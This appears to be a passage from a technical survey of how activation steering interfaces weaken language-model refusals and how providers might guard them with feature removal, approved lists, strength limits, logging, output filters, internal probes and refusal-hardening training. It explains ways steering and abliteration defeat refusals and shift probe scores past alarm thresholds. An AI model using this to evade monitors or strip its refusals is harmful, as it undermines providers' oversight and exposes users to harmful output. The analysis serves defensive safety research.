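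Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) promotes concept-level control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. If a provider relied on it, users with access to steering controls might be able to amplify the concepts the provider had suppressed. To prevent this, the provider would have to lock those concepts and check that amplifying related ones didn't have the same effect.

### Why removal leaves gaps

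Removing a feature from a menu hides one control but leaves the concept in the model. This helps if no remaining control has much the same effect. Leaving out only the links to features, as Daujotas did with the ones for nudity, gives even less protection.

The first problem is that labels usually describe what activates a feature and may not describe what it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference for 6,800 features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the words that its direction appeared to promote. The input score was the share of the feature's most activating tokens that were on this list. The output score measured how much more likely a word on the list became when the feature was turned up. Few features scored highly on both. One had an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81, and turning it up added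 mentions of hair to a story. A reviewer who saw only the text that activated this feature might not have expected that effect.

Goodfire noticed a related weakness in its labels. Many of the most influential features activated on punctuation or formatting tokens, and the labelling model tended to describe the token rather than the information the feature carried about the surrounding text.

The output score may offer a better way to screen for content. Computing it takes only one run of the model per feature, so a provider could scan a whole dictionary for features that promote forbidden words, whatever their labels. The scan wouldn't show whether a feature weakens refusals.

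A feature's label can also be right at one steering strength and wrong at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature labelled as an AI model's disclaimers about itself. Before steering, Qwen3 1.7B gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. As they turned the feature up, the disclaimers disappeared and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, but a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a clean change of voice. A reviewer who tried either feature at only one strength could have missed the change.

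Even with perfect labels, a provider would have to find every feature for a forbidden concept. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which were active on similar inputs, so removing one could leave others that have the same effect. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how larger dictionaries make this worse. For example, a feature for punctuation may split into separate ones for question marks, full stops and commas. The paper also cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts.

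In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a specialised feature activates instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A provider that removed a general feature for violence could therefore still offer specialised features for particular kinds of fighting.

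Near-duplicate features may not have similar labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In standard SAEs, about 26% of the ten most dominant features belonged to such a pair. But among redundant pairs of dominant features, the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, had an average similarity of only 0.43. Two features can thus push the model in similar directions while responding to different text. Comparing directions would catch these duplicates, so a provider that removes a feature should also check the features with the most similar directions.

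Redundancy also affects refusals, since *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found refusal features that stayed dormant until others were suppressed. But the larger problem for the refusal route is still that some damaging features have harmless labels, so no search for forbidden content would remove them.

A provider may be able to identify some troublesome features before testing them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four models. Duan recorded how consistent each feature's effect was and how many other features it disturbed, then predicted these results from statistics available without steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, features the method rated as clean disturbed fewer others on new text, but their effects were no more consistent. The best predictors differed between models, so a provider would have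 to calibrate the method for its own model. Duan didn't measure refusals. For now, the method could help a provider decide which features to test first, but it can't replace testing.

### Testing a short list instead

The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note. If a provider removes 30%, n = 45,500 remain. The number of ways to combine two of them is

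n(n − 1) / 2 ≈ 1.0 billion

and the number of ways to combine three is about 16 trillion. Each combination can also have many different strengths, so the provider can't test them all.

Testing the features individually doesn't solve this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3 1.7B that they could suppress one at a time without spoiling a recipe or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, the model sometimes kept the structure of the text but filled it with placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions. These failures had nothing to do with refusals, but they show that three features can have a joint effect that none has alone.

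If a provider offers only a short list of features, it can practically test every allowed combination. Suppose it approves 50 features, fixes one strength for each and lets users combine no more than two. That gives 50 single settings and 1,225 pairs. Testing each on 100 harmful requests takes 127,500 answers, not many more than the 100,000 that Korznikov and colleagues generated for each set of directions. With three strengths per feature, the total rises to about 1.1 million, which a company could still afford if it used small models and an automated judge.

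A hundred test requests per setting may be too few. A setting that breaks refusals on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of passing, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With 1,000 requests, the chance falls to about 0.004%. A provider that picks its list from thousands of candidates should also retest the selected settings on new requests, because some will have passed by luck.

The tests should include both a fixed set of harmful requests and a program that keeps revising a request based on the steered model's answers, a distinction drawn by Xiong and colleagues. A setting that passes the first test may fail the second. A provider also cannot assume that one approved behaviour is safe because another was. The effects in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* ranged from a large rise in successful attacks to a large fall.

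Approved lists suit products in which people want to adjust things like tone or format. They suit research much less, because researchers often want to explore features that nobody has tested. An interface that accepts custom vectors can't have an approved list.

### What the other controls cover

| Control | Content route | Refusal route | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing features by label | Reduces the choice of content but may leave duplicates | Little protection | Screening results for refusals; no comparable test for content |
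| Short approved list | Strong if the provider tests the outputs | Covers the settings and types of request tested | No test of a complete list |
| Strength limit | Prevents extreme steering | Reduces some failures | Tests at different strengths; none of a limit in a live service |
| Vetted users | Discourages misuse | Discourages misuse but doesn't prevent accidents | No test |
| Logging of settings | Helps after the event | Helps after the event | No test |
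| Output filter | Checks the result | Checks the result | A few failures through Goodfire's API; no overall miss rate |

The September 2024 preview had a documented limit on steering strength. Goodfire recorded each feature's highest value in a sample of text and let users set the feature anywhere between that value and its negative. This limit would have prevented the strength used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

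Limiting a feature to its highest value on real text leaves the content route largely open. The concept is usually prominent in the text that produces that value, so a user who turns the feature up that far may get plenty of the concept. Lower limits should do more to preserve refusals, but they probably wouldn't eliminate the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with SAE features at two relatively low strengths, it still answered one dangerous request in 0.2% and 1% of cases. The strength at which refusals failed most often also differed greatly between models, so each model needs its own limit.

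Limiting each feature separately isn't enough if users can combine them. If k directions are at right angles and a user adds each with strength a, the total push has length

a√k

The combined push from three features is about 1.7 times the push from one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured 1.7 for their three features in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen, where the directions overlapped slightly. A provider should therefore also limit the length of the combined vector.

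Providers also need a sensible way to choose the limit on steering strength. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social bias, Anthropic found a range of strengths outside which the model's abilities declined. Setting the limit where quality starts to drop is difficult because common checks can miss the drop. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which standard checks for repetition and length detected no breakdown, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A limit based only on quality could also be too high for safety, because refusals can fail while general abilities remain intact.

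Vetting reduces the number of people who might misuse an interface and makes it easier to hold users responsible, but it can't stop honest developers from weakening refusals by accident. An invitation also doesn't show that a user passed a safety check. Neither Anthropic nor Guide Labs described screening applicants for harmful intent, and a provider may keep its group of testers small only because it has limited capacity.

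Logs are more useful if they include the steering settings. If they contain only the prompt and the answer, an investigator can't tell whether steering caused a harmful result. If the provider also records the features, their strengths, the model version and the random seed, it can run the request again with and without steering. The steering settings take up little space. A dictionary feature requires only a feature number and a strength, and a custom vector in Llama 3.1 8B requires 4,096 numbers.

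Steering settings can also show that someone is searching for a way past a refusal, such as when an account tries hundreds of directions on the same refused request. Researchers may do this for good reasons, so it helps to know what a user has said they are working on. Anthropic reserved the right to monitor submissions, and Goodfire monitored inputs and outputs, but neither specified whether its records included steering settings. Guide Labs might find it fairly easy to monitor settings, because Clarity already shows users which concepts contributed to each part of an answer.

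### How much can an output filter make up for?

If steering produces harmful answers to a share p of harmful requests, and the output filter misses a share m of those answers, the share of requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user is

p × m

Korznikov and colleagues measured an average p of 4.6% for Llama. If a filter missed 10% of the harmful answers, 0.46% of requests would still get one. If it missed 40%, the figure would be 1.84%.

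The value of m for steered answers is unknown. A provider can't take it from tests on an ordinary model, because the disclaimers and fictional framing seen in the test of Goodfire's API might make steered answers harder to catch. The provider should measure m with steering switched on, separately for each route, since a filter that detects dangerous instructions may be worse at detecting hateful themes.

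The provider could also give the filter the steering settings. If a user has amplified a concept related to violence, for example, the service could apply a stricter threshold or send borderline answers to a larger classifier. This would catch more harmful output but also block more harmless fiction, so the provider would need to measure both kinds of error.

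## Can a monitor inside the model notice a steered generation?

A probe can detect some steered generations that a prompt filter misses, because it reads the activations that steering changes. AI companies already run probes on ordinary traffic, where the probes catch many harmful requests using very little compute. But the published error rates come from unsteered models, and steering can lower a probe's score as well as raise it, so a provider that lets users steer can't rely on a probe alone.

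### How steering changes a probe's score

The simplest probe estimates the probability p that an activation x belongs to a harmful exchange:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of x, b is a learned offset, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train the probe on labelled examples and choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. They can set the threshold on either p or the score w · x + b, since p rises whenever the score does.

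If the probe reads the layer where the user steers, the score becomes

w · (x + a·v) + b = (w · x + b) + a·(w · v)

In the earlier example, a word in a sentence about a holiday has the activation (2, 1, 0), and the direction for the sea is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A sea probe with those same weights as the direction, no offset and an alarm threshold of 2 gives the word a score of 0.6. Steering with a strength of 2 raises the score to 2.6 and sets off the alarm, although the prompt hasn't changed. A probe with the weights (1, 0, 0) would give the same score with and without steering.

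The formula also shows how steering can make a probe fail. The added term a·(w · v) doesn't depend on the input, so steering shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose the threshold is 2, harmful requests score about 3 and harmless ones about 1. A shift of −1.5 lowers the harmful requests to about 1.5, and the probe misses them all. A shift of +1.5 raises the harmless ones to about 2.5, and the probe flags everything. In both cases the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but the threshold no longer separates them. The host of a steering interface knows a and v, so it could subtract the shift. That correction is exact only at the steered layer, because later layers transform the change in more complicated ways.

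A probe's position also affects what it can detect. The layers before the steering point compute their activations from the text so far, so steering affects them only by changing which words the model writes. A probe there would detect a harmful request in the prompt without distortion, which suits the refusal route, but it would detect a concept added through steering only once the concept appeared in the answer. A probe after the steering point could detect the concept earlier, but steering might distort its reading. A provider could use both probes, or run the prompt through the model once without steering to get an undistorted reading from every layer.

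### Reading content from a single feature

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *D-Scope* (2026) that one dictionary feature can be enough to recognise nudity while an image model is generating a picture. They generated 200 pictures with SANA-Sprint, a fast diffusion model, mostly from paired prompts that described the same scene with and without nudity. People then labelled what each picture showed.

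The team used 77 pictures to choose the feature that best separated the two groups, then tested it on 118 pictures of other scenes. Of these, 35 showed nudity and 83 did not. The 83 included 40 difficult cases, such as swimwear and bare limbs. Each picture's score was the feature's average activity in the 16 patches where the feature was most active.

The feature reached an AUROC of 0.980, which means that a randomly chosen nude picture had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-nude one. The test set has 35 × 83 = 2,905 such pairs, so the feature ranked about 58 of them in the wrong order. Averaging over anything from four patches to all 1,024 made almost no difference.

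The network computes this feature before it finishes the picture, so a provider could stop a generation early. But Xu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled demonstration, not a tested moderation system. They set no alarm threshold, and the test pictures came from an unsteered model. A user might add nudity by steering a near-duplicate feature that the monitor doesn't read. In a model that removes noise over several steps, the monitored feature would probably still respond once nudity became visible in the half-finished picture.

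### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

A probe that reads only the prompt's activations may miss steering, because an interface can wait to apply it until the model starts writing its answer. The prompt's activations are then exactly what they would be without steering. To catch content added this way, a probe has to keep reading activations while the model writes.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) gives a more general argument for response-time probing, which reads the activations for the first few tokens of the answer. Some defences intervene only when an activation lies outside a region typical of harmless requests, so they miss an attack whose activation falls inside that region, however often they check. The paper therefore proposes adding a response-time probe that looks for signs of a harmful answer.

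Mitra also reported experiments on seven models, but added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code had left the results unsupported. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments, but it is close to true by definition. It also applies to the proposed remedy, since an attack could produce activations that a response-time probe classifies as harmless. Someone who can steer can do this more easily than someone who can only write prompts, because steering sets the activations directly.

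### Probes in commercial services

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of Anthropic's system, in which a probe screens all traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer of the model and scores each token as the model writes. In training, its score is an average over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

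Cunningham and colleagues also adjust the training because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that beginning as harmful. They instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so it can score the beginning as harmless without a penalty.

A probe like this on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. On some 7,000 saved exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, at the same refusal rate. However, the probe flagged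 harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did. It also did worse when it used fewer layers, so a provider that restricted a probe to the layers before the steering point would probably lose some accuracy.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as a Haiku-based classifier that reads every exchange. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% isn't a false alarm rate.

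Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes with Gemini models that read the same prompts and judge whether the prompts ask for help with a cyberattack. The probe the researchers selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
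| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did about as well as Flash on direct requests but missed about twice as many of the gradual and disguised ones. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The study covered only prompts, so it did not measure how well a probe would catch harmful content in an answer.

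OpenAI runs activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which it released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI built on these safeguards for its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safety checks may interrupt legitimate work but gives no error rates for them. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its research infrastructure also uses activation classifiers, which inspect the model at every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators.

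### Why a good ranking can give a poor alarm

A high AUROC shows that a probe ranks cases well, but a live service needs a fixed threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of harmless cases. Monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 then caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases. On a benchmark for AI agents, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate on that benchmark produced rates of 19% to 20%, though Gao cautions that the benchmark had slightly fewer positive cases than planned. A provider therefore can't tell from the nudity feature's AUROC of 0.980 how many pictures it would catch.

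Changing the model can also make a probe's threshold unreliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary model updates changed the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly moved. Steering should cause the same problem, since it shifts all scores together at the steered layer. The paper estimates the new false alarm rate by running the probe on a stored set of harmless prompts after the update. A provider could do something similar for each steering setting on a short approved list. It would also need harmful test cases to measure how many the probe still catches at the new threshold.

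Custom vectors have no such list, but the provider could still correct for the shift at the steered layer each time or rely more on other checks.

### When a probe learns the wrong cue

A probe may also rely on something that only correlates with harm in its training data. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons, some using raw activations and others using the strengths of SAE features.

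The two kinds performed similarly on most of the test data. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, while features did better on prompts in other languages and encodings (AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90). Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

The researchers could see what the feature-based classifiers relied on, an advantage that matters for steering. One feature that counted strongly towards a verdict of "harmless" was active on instructions for formatting academic papers. Such instructions have nothing to do with whether a request is dangerous, but they appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. When the team added such text to 300 harmful prompts, both types of classifier rated almost all of them harmless.

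The raw-activation classifiers had evidently learned the same cue, but inspecting their weights alone wouldn't have revealed it. Steering could exploit a cue like this without any added text, by turning up a feature that wrongly lowers a probe's score. A provider could check for this before launch by measuring how each feature it offers changes the scores of its own probes. Removing a bad cue can lower test performance, though. After Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting feature and retrained, the classifier did worse on most of the synthetic test sets, probably because the cue had been helping it there.

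### Detecting the steering itself

A monitor could instead look for signs that someone has changed the activations, whatever the concept. Safety researchers often steer models during evaluations and assume that the models can't tell. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested this assumption by training seven language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to say whether someone had injected a concept and, if so, which one.

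They expected this to be possible because steering shifts an activation by a fixed amount, which is easy to spot if it is large compared with the normal variation. If the entries of an activation vary independently, the strength of the signal relative to that variation is

a · √(v₁²/s₁² + v₂²/s₂² + …)

where vⱼ is entry j of the steering direction and sⱼ is the standard deviation of entry j in ordinary activations. A push of 2 along an entry with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a signal of 4, which is hard to miss. The same push along an entry with a standard deviation of 4 gives 0.5, which looks like normal variation.

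The training used 500 concepts, and the test used 121 others. Before training, none of the seven models detected more than about 8% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases, while the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the trained models raised a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test. Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rose with injection strength, from zero at the weakest setting to 56% at twice that strength and 94% at four times.

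The evaluation recorded no false alarms in 125 clean trials, but even a true false alarm rate of 2% would produce that result about 8% of the time. A separate experiment with Gemma 2 9B recorded false alarm rates of 4% to 6%. A service with millions of requests a day would need a much larger test.

A more serious limit is that the models learned to recognise a certain kind of direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built each training direction by comparing activations for a concept with activations for neutral words. Gemma 2 9B also detected at least 64% of injections made with other methods when their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the training directions, but only 1% to 9% when the similarity was below 0.3. The methods the paper lists don't include SAE features, so the result may not carry over to dictionary-based steering.

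The models also learned to ignore random directions, because the training data included random vectors with "no injection" as the correct answer. That suited a study of whether models can recognise concepts, but a monitor meant to protect refusals should detect random directions too, since Korznikov and colleagues found that they weaken refusals about as often as features do.

### Noticing steering without resisting it

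Training the models to detect steering made them easier to steer. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it did in the untrained versions. Part of this rise may be due to more coherent writing. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced garbled text, which counted as a failure, while the trained models gave fluent wrong answers.

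Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the detection training and 23% after it. When the researchers steered both versions towards compliance, the trained one complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often at every strength they tried. Even light retraining can weaken a model's learned refusals, and the detection training included no examples that rewarded the model for answering correctly despite steering.

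The added training also damaged general abilities, most severely in Gemma 2 9B. That model's score fell from 74% to 51% on a general-knowledge test and from 83% to 13% on school mathematics problems. Applying the training at 90% of full strength kept detection intact but raised the scores to only 58% and 33%.

A separate probe that detects steered activations would avoid these drawbacks because it wouldn't change the model. The signal formula suggests that a simple weighted sum of the activations could do much of the detection. But on a hosted steering interface the probe would add little, since the provider already knows which settings each user has chosen. It would be more useful where steering might happen without the provider's knowledge, for example if an intruder or a tampered component changed the activations on the provider's servers.

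### What an output filter does better

An output filter scores only the finished text or picture, so steering can change the score only by changing the output. The filter may still misclassify unusual steered outputs, but it avoids the distortion that steering causes in a probe's readings.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could also get past filters that see only the output by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. Replacing separate checks of the prompt and the answer with a classifier that read them together cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. That advantage probably shrinks in the content route, where the harmless prompt gives the classifier little useful information unless the provider also supplies the steering settings.

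Probes take much less compute than external classifiers, and they make different mistakes. On the saved attacks, the probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. These are good reasons to use a probe alongside an output filter.

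The usual way of combining a probe with a larger, external classifier is risky when users can steer. In Anthropic's system, the classifier checks an exchange only if the probe flags it. This is sensible when users can only write prompts, but a steering setting that lowered the probe's score would also keep the exchange away from the classifier, so one mistake would defeat both checks. A provider could avoid this by sending every steered exchange to the classifier. If the probe would otherwise forward 5.5% of them, the classifier would have to check about 18 times as many steered exchanges, which seems manageable if only a small share of users steer.

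People who run an open model at home can leave out a probe as easily as any other filter. A downloaded copy of the model would keep the ability to report steering, but a report seen only by the person steering wouldn't stop anything.

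## Can refusals and removed concepts be made to survive steering?

On current evidence, refusals and removed concepts can only partly be made to survive steering. Several training methods make it harder to remove the refusal direction from a language model. But steering with harmless features can weaken refusals even when those features barely overlap with that direction. None of the papers that introduced these methods tested them against such features. One defence that worked well against jailbreaks failed when its developers steered against it. Providers can also steer a model towards refusals or away from forbidden concepts. This can help when users only write prompts, but a user who controls the activations can steer the other way.

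### Making the refusal direction hard to find

People who want an open model without refusals often edit its weights to remove the refusal direction permanently, which is called abliteration. This gives them an ordinary model file that they can share and that needs no steering. To find the direction, they compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrain the model so that this comparison reveals very little.

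INSEP works on each activation's reading along the refusal direction. At each layer it measures how well the reading separates the two kinds of request:

d = (average harmful reading − average harmless reading)² / (variance of harmful readings + variance of harmless readings)

Suppose harmful requests have an average reading of 5 and harmless ones 1, and both variances are 1. Then d = 16/2 = 8, and the reading separates the two groups well. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.16/2 = 0.08 and the groups overlap almost completely. Because the formula for d divides by the variances, the model can't lower d just by shrinking all its activations.

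A model could also lower d by forgetting how to refuse. INSEP therefore rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. It also trains the model to refuse even when the answer already begins by agreeing to help. At each step, INSEP picks the requests that are currently easiest to separate, so the training concentrates on what an attacker could still use.

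Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edited the weights. The fifth, called prefilling, makes the model continue from an opening that agrees to help. A classifier scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The average score across all attacks and models was 0.499 without a defence and 0.083 with INSEP. The other defences averaged between 0.162 and 0.586, and one of them led to more harmful answers than using no defence.

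A low harm score can also mean that a defence has broken the model. On Llama 3.2 1B, a defence called LAT cut the harm score to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless test requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harm, answer quality, refusals of harmless requests and general knowledge into one score. INSEP averaged 0.80 on this score, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models.

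The protection against abliteration seems to come from reducing separability. When the team trained Qwen2.5 7B without that goal, harm under standard abliteration rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

The defended model still represents harmful and harmless requests differently. On Llama 3.2 1B, the AUROC along the refusal direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance level, but another direction still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. Removing that second direction didn't bring back harmful answers, so a direction can distinguish harmful requests without controlling whether the model refuses them. Providers that use probes should still be able to recognise harmful requests by training a probe on the defended model.

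INSEP has two weaknesses. The standard version protects the activations at only one position in the prompt, and attackers who searched several positions raised the worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.33. A version that protects five positions lowered it to 0.13 but took longer to train. The more serious weakness is retraining. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the INSEP model's harm score was 0.717, almost the same as the 0.727 for an undefended model. The other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790, so none gave much protection either.

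None of the attacks steered the model while it ran. Brugere and colleagues mention SAE features that control refusal, but treat steering with them as a separate threat because it leaves no edited model to pass on. INSEP would probably also resist someone who tried to remove the same estimated direction at run time, since the estimate would be just as poor. It is an open question whether INSEP resists someone who adds a different vector.

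### Giving attackers a decoy

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal direction in place and rewrites a small number of little-used neurons so that a harmful request also produces a much stronger signal at right angles to it. Attackers who look for the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests then mostly find this decoy, and removing it leaves much of the refusal mechanism working.

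Suppose that the average difference between harmful and harmless activations consists of a refusal part of length s and a decoy part of length D. Since the two are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction is

s / √(s² + D²)

With s = 1 and D = 10, this is about 0.10. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general limit on the overlap, which also covers attackers who remove several directions at once. They show that a strong decoy keeps the overlap small, but a small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

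The decoy has to respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. For large positive refusal readings, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the reading, so a reading of 4 produces about 16 times as much decoy as a reading of 1. Simpler defences that transformed the activations linearly failed once attackers re-estimated the refusal direction on the defended model. For instance, when the defence rotated the refusal direction, the model still complied with 68% of harmful requests.

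This paper did test run-time changes to the activations. With its refusal direction removed at run time, Llama 3 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 85.1% without the defence and 1.8% with it. The defence also kept the rate below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Against Heretic, an automated tool that edits weights, the defence lowered the rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

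Attackers did much better when they estimated the direction again after each removal, for up to eight rounds. The worst-case rate on Llama 3 8B then reached 65%. It reached 58% with the best of the other defences, so the problem affects the whole approach, not only decoys. The eight rounds also made the model's writing noticeably worse, which might deter some attackers.

Adding the decoy to a model takes about two minutes on one GPU, while the defences that retrain the model take one to fifteen hours. With the decoy, Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 68.1% to 66.8%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, and an extra repair step raised it to 99.2%.

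Muhamed and colleagues assume that attackers don't retrain the model and can't get the original version. The second assumption is reasonable for a new model if the provider releases only the hardened weights, but it fails for models such as Llama 3 8B, whose original weights are already public. Hardening an existing model can still help honest users who download the new copy, but an attacker can use the original.

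### Varying the wording of refusals

The refusal direction may be easy to remove partly because refusals sound alike. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* shows how repeated openings can push many training examples in the same direction, and tests whether more varied openings help.

The paper measures the variety of openings with a quantity called stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the training signal. For the first words of a set of refusals, it has a simple formula:

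stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. The resulting activations vary much less, because the rest of the network also shapes them. In the paper's one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, the stable rank of the differences in activations between refused and harmless requests was only about 1 to 3.

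In the main test, versions of the model learned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, each using between 1 and 16 different first tokens in its refusals. The paper compared these versions at the point where each first refused about 60% of the questions. Versions that learned more varied refusals had more varied activations and kept more of their refusals when the attack removed a single direction at run time.

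This change would take little extra work, since providers write or generate refusal examples anyway. But the evidence comes from one small model and a small set of questions, and the paper calls varied refusals "unlikely a complete defense". It didn't test attacks that remove several directions, and it explicitly leaves out SAE steering. The result fits the idea that openings matter, but it doesn't show whether varied openings would protect a model when steering makes a compliant opening more likely. They might not, because one compliant opening would still be enough to start a compliant answer, even if the model had more ways to start a refusal.

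### Treating disguised requests like plain ones

A model often refuses a plain harmful request by a wide margin but refuses a disguised version only narrowly or not at all. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) try to close that gap by training the model so that its activations just before the answer begins are the same for a disguised request as for the plain one.

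The training minimises the sum, over all layers and the last few tokens of the prompt, of

‖x(disguised) − x(plain)‖²

Here x(disguised) is the activation in the model being trained, and x(plain) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The two prompts differ in wording but end with the same markers, usually about six tokens, for the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The method compares activations only at those tokens. It needs pairs of prompts but no example answers, which is convenient for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Shah and colleagues also train on harmless prompts to limit the damage to ordinary use.

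They tested five reasoning models, using about 100 pairs of harmful prompts for each. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 4% or lower for four of the five. In a harder test, another model learned through trial and error to attack each defended model. It succeeded almost every time against the undefended models and almost never against three of the defended ones. Scores on general knowledge fell by a few percentage points.

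The defence also worked when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning in which it had already decided to comply. A version trained on whole answers often complied, while the version trained on activations usually still refused. This suggests that the refusal was already present in the activations before the model began to reason.

Shah and colleagues then tested whether steering could undo the defence. They found a single direction that captured much of what the training had changed. Subtracting this direction strongly from the defended version of Qwen3 8B made the model comply with most jailbreaks, and adding it to the original model led to refusals of almost all of them. They saw a similar pattern in the other models. So the defence resisted a determined attacker who could only write prompts, but failed against one who could edit the activations.

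This was a demanding test, because the researchers knew how the defence worked and had both versions of the model. Steering with ordinary harmless features might do less damage. It tends to affect disguised requests most, because the model refuses them by only a small margin, so training that widened the margin should help refusals survive small disturbances. That would protect developers who weaken refusals by accident, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

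### The missing test

| Defence | Steering at run time | Permanent edits to the weights | Retraining on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Not tested | Low harm on average across eight models | 100 steps undid it |
| Decoy directions | Resisted simple removal of the refusal direction; failed in most cases after repeated removal | Reduced harmful compliance from 88.7% to 18% on Llama 3 8B | Not tested |
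| Varied refusals | Lost fewer refusals when one direction was removed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Activation consistency training | Steering along the defence's own direction undid it | Not tested | Not tested |

All the run-time tests in the table concern directions closely tied to refusal. None of them covers the random directions and harmless features that Korznikov and colleagues added. Even the most damaging of those features barely overlapped with the refusal direction, so someone can use them without looking for that direction. Hiding the refusal direction, or putting a decoy next to it, may make no difference to this kind of attack.

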